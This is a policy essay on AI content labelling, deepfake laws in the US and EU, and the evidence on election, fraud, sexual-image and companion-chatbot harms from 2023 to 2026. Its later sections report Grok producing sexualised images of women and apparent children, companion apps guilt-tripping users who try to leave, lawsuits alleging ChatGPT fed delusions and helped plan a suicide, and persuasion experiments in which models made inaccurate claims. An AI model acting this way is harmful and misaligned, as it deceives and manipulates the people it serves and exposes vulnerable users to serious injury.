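Platforms label AI-generated content inconsistently. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a video from OpenAI's generator Sora, with its provenance metadata intact, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin, and it put the notice in the video's description, where few would look. The same year Indicator, a publication about online deception, posted just over 500 AI-made images and videos on several large platforms, which correctly labelled about 30% of them. Both tests used content from well-known generators, and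 the people posting it did not try to hide that it was AI-made. By then, most of the platform companies had promised to improve their labelling.

### Promises to the White House and in Munich

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to develop watermarks, provenance metadata or both so that users could tell when audio or visual content came from AI, but it did not cover text. The companies also promised outside testing and better protection of their models' parameters against theft.

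Gebru and her colleagues had called for laws on synthetic media four months earlier, and Public Citizen had called for notices on everything. The companies accepted neither proposal. They chose a kind of marking that some of them had been developing since 2021, for the media in which it worked best, and nobody could fine them if they failed. Although the groups may have made the subject more urgent, the companies set their own terms.

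President Biden's executive order of October 2023 went a little further, telling the Commerce Department to study ways of authenticating and labelling content and to prepare guidance that federal agencies could apply to their own content. It did not require private companies to label anything. Its reporting duties for developers of the most powerful models were more demanding. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. By then the department's standards agency had published its report on synthetic content, which companies can still use voluntarily.

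On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI, TikTok and X signed an accord on AI in that year's elections. They pledged to attach provenance signals where they could, try to detect deceptive deepfakes of candidates and "respond appropriately" to them. The accord did not require anyone to remove a deepfake, and its commitments ran only to the end of 2024. It was a poor substitute for groups that wanted binding rules before the American vote, and it gave regulators a reason to wait.

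### The petition to the Federal Election Commission

One regulator gave that reason explicitly. Public Citizen had asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign-finance law, to act against deepfakes of candidates. In June 2023 the commissioners split 3–3, so the FEC did not even invite comments. Public Citizen called this shocking "even for a notoriously feckless agency" and tried again on 13 July.

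Its legal argument relied on an old ban on fraudulent misrepresentation, under which a candidate may not pretend to speak for an opponent in a way that damages the opponent. Public Citizen argued that the ban should cover deepfakes that put invented words into an opponent's mouth, unless the advertisement clearly disclosed that AI had made the content. This time the commissioners agreed unanimously to invite comments and received more than 2,000. On 19 September 2024 they decided against making a rule, according to the FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024). They instead issued an interpretation that the existing ban was "technology neutral" and applied to AI as it did to forged signatures.

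*Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule* supported the interpretive rule and said it provided the clarity people had asked for. However, The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* points out that the rule binds nobody outside the agency and leaves open the question Public Citizen wanted answered, whether a deepfake of a candidate counts as misrepresentation.

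In *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey on Notification of Disposition*, Cooksey argued that the ban covers someone who disguises the source of a message, like the Republican campaign that mailed an attack on a Democrat under a local Democratic letterhead in 2000. In his view, an advertisement that names its real sponsor falls outside the ban, however false its contents. He also noted that the law binds only candidates and their agents, so outside groups, which pay for much political advertising, could have carried on as before. Public Citizen had admitted this.

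The legal case against the petition was strong, but Cooksey also made two arguments about the technology. He wrote that people could still tell much AI content from the real thing, and quoted the petition's concession that a careful viewer could find the flaws in a deepfake. He also thought that industry's watermarks and detectors were making AI content easy to identify. In this dispute the opponent of regulation had the lower estimate of AI's capability, while Public Citizen's case depended on deepfakes being convincing. Cooksey's estimate now looks too low. By June 2026 the law-firm alert *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) described imitations in recent campaigns as "almost indistinguishable" from real voices and likenesses.

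No new petition could have succeeded before the November 2026 midterm elections. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) reported in October that the FEC was down to two members. Without enough commissioners, it could not write rules, open investigations or issue fines, according to Raw Story's *'We are hobbled'* (2026).

### State laws and the First Amendment

The states moved much faster. Texas and California passed laws in 2019, before the public had used chatbots like ChatGPT, and Minnesota, Washington and Michigan followed in 2023. Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* recorded twenty more states passing laws between January 2024 and the spring of 2025. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States* counted 28 states in January 2026. MultiState's overview that summer, *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, counted 31, including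 some whose laws the courts had blocked.

Public Citizen campaigned for these laws and kept the most detailed list of them. In its *Tracker*, updated in June 2026, every successful bill had support from both parties. This suggests the campaign met little resistance from legislators, who could themselves be targets of candidate deepfakes. But the *Tracker* also lists dozens of failed bills, and governors vetoed bills in Louisiana in 2024 and Virginia in 2025, though Louisiana passed a law in June 2026.

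Most of the laws let a campaign use a deepfake if it carries a disclaimer, and many apply only in the 90 days before an election. MultiState lists Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas as states that ban deceptive deepfakes even with a disclaimer. Colorado also requires metadata that records which tool made the deepfake and when. A careful campaign can easily comply with that rule, but an anonymous forger has no reason to, and uploading the file may strip the metadata.

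The courts have been hostile to several of these laws:

| Law | What it required | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | No deceptive AI content about candidates near an election; satire needed a disclaimer | Blocked in October 2024, struck down in August 2025 |
| California AB 2655 | Large platforms had to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported | Struck down in August 2025 |
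| Hawaii Act 191 | No deceptive media that risked harming a candidate or changing votes, unless it carried a disclaimer | Struck down in January 2026 |
| Montana SB 25 | No AI misrepresentation of candidates in campaign material | Blocked in September 2026, for two plaintiffs only |
| Minnesota's 2023 law | A crime to share a deepfake knowingly, with intent to harm a candidate or sway a vote, within 90 days of it | X's early challenge failed in December 2025; free-speech question open |

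The California case began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos, posted a parody in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Newsom denounced it and signed the two bills that September. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), written by Kohls's lawyers, explains that the required disclaimer was too large to fit on his videos. Judge John Mendez found that such a compulsory notice would "kill the joke". According to The Washington Times (2025), he accepted that deepfakes posed significant risks to elections but held that the state could not deal with them by censorship. He struck down the duty on platforms for a different reason, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. California appealed, and both sides had filed their main arguments by March 2026.

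Hawaii required the disclaimer on election deepfakes to stay on screen throughout a video, in letters at least as large as any others in it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) explains why the court struck down the requirement. The First Amendment protects most false speech. Long-standing exceptions such as fraud and defamation usually require actual harm, but Hawaii's law required only a risk of harm. The state therefore had to show that no less restrictive measure would work, and it could not, because its own expert agreed that teaching media literacy would help.

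The two sides' experts also disagreed about whether deepfakes differ from other lies. The state's expert thought them so realistic, memorable and quick to spread that a correction would come too late. The other side's expert replied that the same was true of written lies. If that is right, a law specific to AI is hard to justify, whatever AI can do. EPIC's favoured ban on deceiving voters "regardless of the means" avoids this particular objection. The challengers in Hawaii argued that the state already had a law against knowingly publishing false information about when and where to vote. The court found that the state had not shown its existing laws to be insufficient.

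The Montana case shows that such a law can cover material very unlike what its supporters feared. A political committee altered photographs of candidates on its flyers, adding pride flags and preferred pronouns, which anyone could have done by hand. Three candidates complained and the state began an investigation. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, the court found that protecting elections was a compelling aim but that the law was too broad for it. The order protects only the committee and its treasurer, so Montana can still apply the law to everyone else.

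Minnesota's ban is stricter than any of these, and it survived X's first attempt to overturn it. The judge dismissed the argument that had defeated California's duty on platforms, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. She did not rule on free speech. X had not shown that the law could harm it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*.

Civil society groups argued on both sides in court. EPIC defended the California law in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025), while two free-speech organisations, FIRE and TechFreedom, opposed it in their *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026). Public Citizen had argued that a label "doesn't favor any political party or candidate". That is true, but it does not answer the objection that the state is forcing speakers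 to add words to their own message.

Laws against sexual deepfakes have done better. Forty-six states had one in January 2026, by Ballotpedia's count, and the federal Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove such material when the person shown has not consented. In September 2026 a judge let Minnesota enforce its law against apps that "undress" people in photographs while xAI's challenge continues (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026). These laws protect an identifiable victim and have little effect on political debate. The groups were more alarmed by the threat to democracy, but in those cases a court has a much less definite injury to consider.

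### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which is not constrained by the First Amendment, makes marking a general duty. Under Article 50, companies that make generative systems must mark the output so that software can recognise it, and must make sure people know when they are talking to a machine. Organisations that use these systems must label deepfakes. They must also label AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Works of art and satire need only a discreet notice. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

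The Commission had proposed the notices for chatbots and deepfakes in April 2021, two years before the groups' reports, so the notices would probably have become law without the reports. The duty on companies to mark all output in a form software can read was added during the negotiations after ChatGPT. Campaigners, members of the European Parliament and the companies behind C2PA were all discussing marking by then, so it is hard to credit any one of them. The rule on deepfakes and public-interest text is close to what the Norwegian Consumer Council asked for in June 2023, but the council published after the Parliament had adopted its position, which suggests agreement more than influence.

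The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026. According to the code, six independent experts wrote it over three rounds of consultation with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rightsholders and governments. Signing is voluntary and adds no duties, but gives a company a simpler way to show that it obeys the law. The code includes an optional EU icon for labels. Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

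The exemptions follow the technology's limits quite closely. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI generated content* lists translations, source code and short outputs among the content that companies need not mark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had used a line of code as an example of text that nobody could reliably watermark, because each symbol almost determines the next. Their detector also cannot work on a handful of words. The law is already affecting longer text. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic set out how it would mark text from its model Claude. Because the duty applies to every company selling in Europe, it removes much of the fear of losing customers that had held OpenAI back in 2024.

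By early December 2026, the full duty had applied for only a few days, too short to measure how well companies comply. The duty also cannot ensure that output is marked when someone runs a model at home with the marking step removed.

### Duties for the most capable models

Some groups wanted the AI Act to reach well beyond labels. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute published a brief, backed by more than 50 experts and organisations, arguing that the Act should cover general-purpose models. At the time, a company that trained such a model could hope that the heavy duties would fall instead on whoever used it for something risky, such as sorting job applications.

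The brief argued that the law should define general-purpose AI broadly enough to cover more than chatbots. It said these models carry risks of their own, which pass to every product that other companies build on them, and that regulation should therefore cover a model's whole life, including its design and the choice of training data. It also said that developers should not be able to escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer, and that lawmakers should avoid narrow tests that companies could pass by ticking boxes.

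This holds whether a model reasons or only remixes its training data, because a flaw in that data spreads to the many products built on the model. Several of the brief's supporters, including Timnit Gebru, were well-known critics of talk about powerful digital minds. Yet the brief asked for control over how companies build their largest models, which people worried about losing control of AI also wanted. The Future of Life Institute was lobbying for the same extension of the Act.

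The groups again joined a debate that had already started. National governments had added general-purpose AI to their version of the Act in December 2022, and parliamentary committees approved duties for foundation models a month after the brief. The more serious threat to these duties came in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation through codes of conduct, partly to protect European start-ups such as Mistral. Binding duties survived the final negotiations that December. Advocates of regulation can reasonably claim some credit for that, though no one could measure how much.

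Under the Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The law presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

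A separate code of practice from July 2025 covers transparency, copyright and safety for these models. Civil society groups were among the nearly 1,000 participants in the drafting, but Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, complained that the largest developers had their own meetings with the drafters. Under the safety chapter, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Of these, only manipulation was prominent in the consumer groups' 2023 reports.

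Regulators now work with these companies on questions that the early reports barely raised. At a meeting in July 2026, Uuk reports, the Commission's AI Office and the code's signatories discussed how monitoring people's use of a model after release can help reveal systemic risks. They also discussed clauses that would let a developer relax its safeguards if a competitor released an unsafe model first. The AI Office insisted that a developer could invoke such a clause only in exceptional circumstances and with evidence. Participants also addressed an old complaint from creators and the information that companies must publish about the programs they use to collect text and pictures from the web.

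## How the predicted harms turned out, 2024 to 2026

Lawmakers and judges argued about election deepfakes, but researchers who counted them found far fewer in 2024 than many people had feared. There is much clearer evidence of harm from AI-generated sexual images and emotional dependence on chatbots, though none of the three long reports of spring 2023 put either first.

### Forecasts and early doubts

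In *Misinformation reloaded*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) collected predictions of "the next misinformation nightmare" and a "tech-enabled Armageddon". The forecasters expected AI to make false content more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to each reader. Simon, Altay and Mercier thought all of these fears were overblown.

They argued that a larger supply of misinformation matters only if people want more than they can already find. Misinformation was already free and abundant, but the average internet user saw very little of it because a small, very active minority did most of the reading and sharing.

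On quality, they noted that Photoshop had been able to make convincing fakes for decades. They added that AI would also help honest journalists, and that reliable news has a far larger audience than misinformation. They estimated that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable news to shift the balance toward misinformation. On tailoring, they noted that a propagandist still has to pay to reach people, even if the message is cheap to write.

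Simon, Altay and Mercier accepted that people often could not tell AI output from human work, so their argument did not assume that the models were weak. They based it on how people choose what to read and whom to believe. They admitted that most of their evidence came from rich democracies. In a note, they set aside the possibility that chatbots might befriend people and then feed them falsehoods, which they called "entirely speculative". They also warned that alarm about democracy could draw attention away from scams and non-consensual pornography.

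### Counting the fakes of 2024

The most detailed count is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They examined all 78 cases that *WIRED* had collected from elections around the world in 2024, judged whether each was meant to deceive, and estimated what the deceptive ones would have cost to make without AI.

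Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. A Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. Four of the other 39 cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces. Every deceptive item could have been made without AI for a few hundred dollars at most, by hiring an actor or a video editor. Kapoor and Narayanan also cited a count by the News Literacy Project, in which "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, appeared in the US campaign seven times as often as AI content.

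The list that Kapoor and Narayanan analyzed contains only what journalists noticed, so it is weak evidence about private messages or small local races. They were also evaluating their own forecast, since they had publicly predicted that there would be no flood of AI misinformation, but anyone can check their method. The German Marshall Fund's list, which started in September 2023, is longer, but its 133 entries are still few for a year in which about half the world could vote.

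The argument about cost is weaker than it looks. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that the fake Biden call in New Hampshire took 20 minutes and $1 to make. At a few hundred dollars each, one recording is cheap, but a thousand different ones are expensive. The difficulty of getting anyone to listen is more likely what held forgers back.

That call was close to the AI-written scripts EPIC warned in 2023 would scare people away from voting. But nobody repeated it on that scale in the 2024 campaign. Federal regulators fined the political consultant behind the call $6 million, though a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in June 2025. PolitiFact quoted Bruce Schneier as saying that AI did not drive two of the biggest false stories of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief.

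The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, monitored news reports and other public sources to track several elections. King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations* (2024) reports that a study the institute published in May 2024 found examples of AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections that had taken place since January 2023 or were still to come in 2024. The institute confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election that July, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). There were 11 such cases across the French and European elections, the counter-terrorism research site Europarabct reported. In its final report, the institute described the volumes in the US campaign as "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate", as quoted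 in *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024) by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

In January 2025, Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute told a committee of the British parliament that the institute had found no conclusive evidence that AI content meaningfully affected any 2024 election result. *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)* gives two reasons: there was little AI content compared with ordinary false statements, and the people who consumed it mostly agreed with it already.

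"No conclusive evidence" is weaker than evidence of no effect. A count of viral posts does not show how a fake affected the people who saw it. Researchers would need to compare them with similar voters who did not see it, which is hard to do after an election. Stockwell did find other kinds of damage. Some voters were unsure whether real material was genuine. Internet users accused a real candidate of being AI-generated because his photograph looked edited, and he received abuse.

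Meta's own figures support this. Clegg (2024), in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections, and that covert influence networks had gained only a little productivity from AI. Meta had an obvious interest in reporting this, and the percentage leaves out AI content that fact-checkers never saw or did not recognise.

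One of Clegg's figures supports those who were worried. In the month before the US election, Meta's image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of President Biden and the presidential and vice-presidential candidates. Many of those requests were probably jokes, and one person could make hundreds. Still, the refusals suggest that safeguards helped keep the counts low. Google and OpenAI also limited their chatbots' answers about the election. If these safeguards helped, 2024 is a poor guide to a year in which companies relax them or forgers switch to models without any.

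### Chatbots as persuaders

The counts dealt mostly with pictures, recordings and videos. Experiments in 2025 tested conversations in which a chatbot argues back, a case the early forecasts had barely covered.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest of these persuasion experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). They assigned 76,977 British adults to talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, or to a control group. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The average conversation lasted nine minutes, and the average effect was 9.4 points. The most persuasive version of OpenAI's GPT-4o tested moved people by nearly 12 points.

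GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word written message, and the newer GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained.

Tailoring the argument to the individual, which forecasters had worried about most, added less than half a point, so the early sceptics were right about this. Asking the model to supply facts and evidence worked better, making it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. But with that instruction, 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, since another model did not become more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up.

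Small models can also be made persuasive. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had an open model with 8 billion parameters write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and used a second model to choose the one most likely to change the participant's mind. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with an earlier version of GPT-4o. A campaign or a foreign government would therefore not need a leading AI company's permission to use a model this persuasive.

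A companion study in *Nature*, *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), tested chatbots that argued for one of the two main candidates before the American election of 2024 and the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025. The effects were larger than is usual for video advertisements. In the American experiment, one in 21 people who had not planned to vote for Kamala Harris said they would after talking to a pro-Harris bot, and a pro-Trump bot won over one in 35, according to Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters*. In Canada and Poland the figure was roughly one in ten. On a state ballot measure, where party loyalty mattered less, a chatbot raised support among sceptics by nearly 15 points (PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*).

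The newest results come from *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which had 19,145 participants. In August 2025, the study compared four chatbots with a real campaign video on whether illegal immigrants should get cheaper state college tuition. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3 on average. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, using an older model, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

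That comparison favours the chatbot in that it had people's attention for longer. The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical conversation ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. The extra time may explain some of the chatbot's advantage, though a television advertisement cannot hold people's attention for that long.

### From changed minds to changed votes

Joshua Kalla, who co-wrote the 2026 experiment, also wrote a 2017 review with David Broockman that is one of the best reasons for caution about that experiment. The review, which Simon and Altay quote in *Don't Panic Yet* (2025), combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections and found that the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. In a later field experiment, eight months of online advertising to about two million voters produced only small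 changes in turnout.

A campaign video can move opinion by 13.5 points in a survey, while real campaigns hardly change how people vote. The two results are not directly comparable, because the first concerns a policy and the second a choice between candidates whom voters already know well. But they show that much of the effect measured in a survey can disappear by the time people vote. If ordinary advertising has almost no effect in a general election, a chatbot that is 50% more persuasive could still have very little.

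Several things explain the loss. Participants are paid for their attention, whereas most people outside a study would close the chat window. Researchers also usually measure the effect within minutes. In the *Nature* experiments, people knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). In a real campaign, the other side can answer, perhaps with its own chatbot.

The number of votes a campaign could gain from a chatbot depends heavily on how many voters agree to talk to it. If a campaign invited a million opposing voters and 1% accepted, it would hold 10,000 conversations. If one in 21 of those voters switched, it would gain about 480 votes, and if 40% of the switches lasted until election day, it would keep about 190. If 10% accepted, it would keep about 1,900, enough to decide a close local race. This estimate is rough because the number of invitations and the acceptance rates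 are invented, and the rates at which voters switched and stayed switched come from different experiments.

The evidence from 2024 does not settle whether AI will harm later elections. In a survey of eight countries that year, cited by Simon and Altay, only 7% of people used generative AI for political news. That share could rise as people turn to chatbots for advice without any prompting from campaigns. The models have also become more persuasive since then. Stockwell warned that local elections are more exposed, since voters may be more open-minded about the candidates and fewer fact-checkers cover those races.

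Deepfakes have continued to appear. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. It was a plain attempt to cheat voters, but it failed, and Connolly won by a landslide. The same month, Senate Republicans in the United States released an AI video of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer speaking words he had given a news outlet as a quotation. That video is harder to classify because the quotation was real but the footage of him saying it was fake.

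There is much less evidence on the US midterms of November 2026 than on the 2024 elections. In April, The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) quoted Sarah Kreps, a technology-policy scholar at Cornell, who thought state laws were trying to solve "yesterday's problems". Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology wanted the platforms to renew their 2024 election promises. Like the 2023 forecasts, these are warnings from informed people in the middle of a campaign, and they include no estimate of how many votes were changed.

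### Voice clones and fraud

In December 2025 Public Citizen told a US House committee that the harms of AI were "no longer speculative". In *From Principles to Policy*, Branch (2025) listed harms including deepfake interference in elections, AI-made images of child sexual abuse and large-scale fraud. The evidence for the abuse images and the fraud is much better than the evidence for election interference.

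The 2023 reports predicted fraud fairly accurately. EPIC put scams in its opening chapter, and the Norwegian Consumer Council noted that Microsoft had announced a model said to imitate a voice from three seconds of audio. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the finance chief, were deepfakes. In May 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were using AI-generated voice messages to impersonate senior American officials.

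The scale of voice-cloning fraud is harder to establish. The FBI's *Internet Crime Report* put reported losses at $16.6 billion for 2024, a third more than the year before. Consumers reported $12.5 billion in fraud losses to the FTC that year, including $2.95 billion lost to impostors. The two totals overlap, and neither separates fraud that used cloned voices from other fraud. Victims often cannot tell whether a voice was cloned. Fraud was also growing before voice cloning became cheap, so the increase cannot all be due to AI.

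Early sceptics recognised that a better imitation helps fraud more than it helps election propaganda. A thief needs to deceive only one frightened parent or obedient accountant, whereas a propagandist needs to sway many people slightly, and most of them will not care. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore left the four financial scams out of their argument about misinformation.

### Sexual images without consent

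The Norwegian Consumer Council cited a study which found that 96% of deepfakes were sexual images of women who had not consented to them. It also foresaw that open models would let people make such images of someone who was not famous. It gave the subject only one paragraph, in a section on disinformation, even though the 96% figure was evidence for ranking it higher.

The problem has since grown much larger. In late December 2025 users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to undress women in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group whose test of Google's Bard both American reports had cited, examined a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images. It estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate does not establish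 how many showed real people who had not consented, but even a small fraction would mean a very large number of victims. Grok was also a mainstream product that people could use without downloading a model or having technical skill.

Figures on child abuse material are also easy to misread. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the official American reporting line, received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the great majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found abuse images in data collected for training AI. That is disturbing evidence about training data, but it reveals little about how many new images people made. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such images, provides a better measure of new material. Its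 analysts confirmed 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before.

Stockwell described deepfake pornography of female politicians during Britain's 2024 election campaign and feared that it would discourage women from standing. If it does, AI may affect elections more by changing who stands than by changing how people vote, although nobody has measured this. Labelling these images as AI-generated does not prevent the harm, because they humiliate the women even when everyone knows they are fake.

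### Chatbots that act like friends

In 2023 the Norwegian Consumer Council, which had called simulated emotion "inherently manipulative", pointed out that developers choose whether a chatbot behaves like a person. It worried that children might become dependent on "friends as a service". It also described how Snapchat's chatbot had advised a researcher posing as a 13-year-old girl about having sex with a 31-year-old.

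The harms alleged since then are worse than anything in that report. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had become his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use. Seven more suits followed in November, four over suicides and the others over delusions and mental breakdowns.

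Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states did so on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot fed delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

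A complaint gives one side's account, and causation is the hardest thing to establish in these cases. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would have been in danger without ChatGPT, and some may have received good advice from it. ChatGPT's design matters a great deal because so many people in crisis use it, but the estimate doesn't measure how many of them it harms.

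In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues reported a four-week experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT. Those who used it most each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But the researchers assigned only the kind of chat, not the time people spent on it, so heavy use may have been a result of loneliness as well as a cause.

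De Freitas and colleagues tested the charge of manipulation more directly in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). When users of six popular companion apps said goodbye, the app tried to keep them in the conversation in more than a third of cases, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss, though one of the six apps never did this. In follow-up experiments, such messages made people write up to 14 times more after saying goodbye, often out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

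That last detail counts against the word "inherently", since a chatbot can sound friendly without pressing anyone to stay. It also supports the council's more useful point, that such behaviour is a design choice and regulators can therefore forbid it. The plaintiffs in the lawsuits likewise blame the company and its design decisions, which fits the moral version of the no-agency claim.

Lawmakers have so far chosen milder remedies than the council wanted. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. A California law that took effect in January 2026 adds protections for minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break, and lets injured users sue. Neither law bans simulated affection, and the Replika case had already suggested that reminders are a weak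 defence. Character.AI, a companion service that families had also sued over teenagers' deaths, went further in November 2025 by barring under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters.

| Harm forecast in 2023 | What happened by late 2026 | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI disinformation changes election results | Few deceptive cases in 2024; chatbots now outdo campaign videos in experiments | Fairly good on the low volume in 2024; weak on votes, especially for 2026 |
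| People stop trusting genuine material | Some voters confused; real people accused of being AI | Mostly individual cases |
| Voice clones and deepfakes used for fraud | Large thefts and repeated official warnings | Strong that it happens; weak on AI's share of losses |
| Sexual images made without consent | Mass production on a mainstream platform; sharp rise in AI abuse videos | Strong, though some widely quoted totals count other things |
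| Chatbots manipulate people's emotions | Guilt and pressure found in popular apps; suits allege deaths and delusions | Good on design; unsettled on how many people it harms |

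## Whether models only remix, tested 2023 to 2026

The record of harms hardly tests the claim that models only remix their training data, because a model that did only that could still clone a voice, turn a photograph into a fake nude or flatter a lonely teenager. Better evidence came from studies of what models store and compute, and in 2026 from mathematics. Models stored more of their training data than many defenders of AI had accepted, but they also solved mathematical problems that no person had solved.

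### Copied pictures and books

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, published in January 2023, the month the artists sued, proved that Stable Diffusion had memorised some of its training pictures. Nicholas Carlini, the lead author of the 2022 study of memorised text, and other researchers gave the model captions from its training data and generated hundreds of pictures from each one. Every picture starts from fresh noise, so the results should differ. If many of them came out nearly identical, the model had probably memorised an original. The researchers reported more than a hundred near-identical copies from Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen, including photographs of identifiable people and trademarked logos. Typing the name "Ann Graham Lotz" was enough to reproduce one portrait.

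The researchers tried to extract the 350,000 pictures that appeared most often in Stable Diffusion's training data and recovered only 109, or about one in 3,200. Those were the pictures the model was most likely to have memorised, so the rate for an ordinary picture is presumably even lower, though the method may have missed some copies.

Models reproduce some books much more readily. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. They calculated how likely a model was to continue a passage with exactly the words in the book. The test is strict because the probabilities of the individual tokens are multiplied together. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.9 will reproduce a 50-token passage about once in 200 attempts, while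 one that gives each token 0.99 will do so about 60% of the time. General skill at English can't produce the second rate, so a rate that high is evidence that the model memorized the passage.

Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the whole of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and could produce almost all of it when given the first few words. Cooper and colleagues concluded that both sides in the copyright lawsuits had oversimplified.

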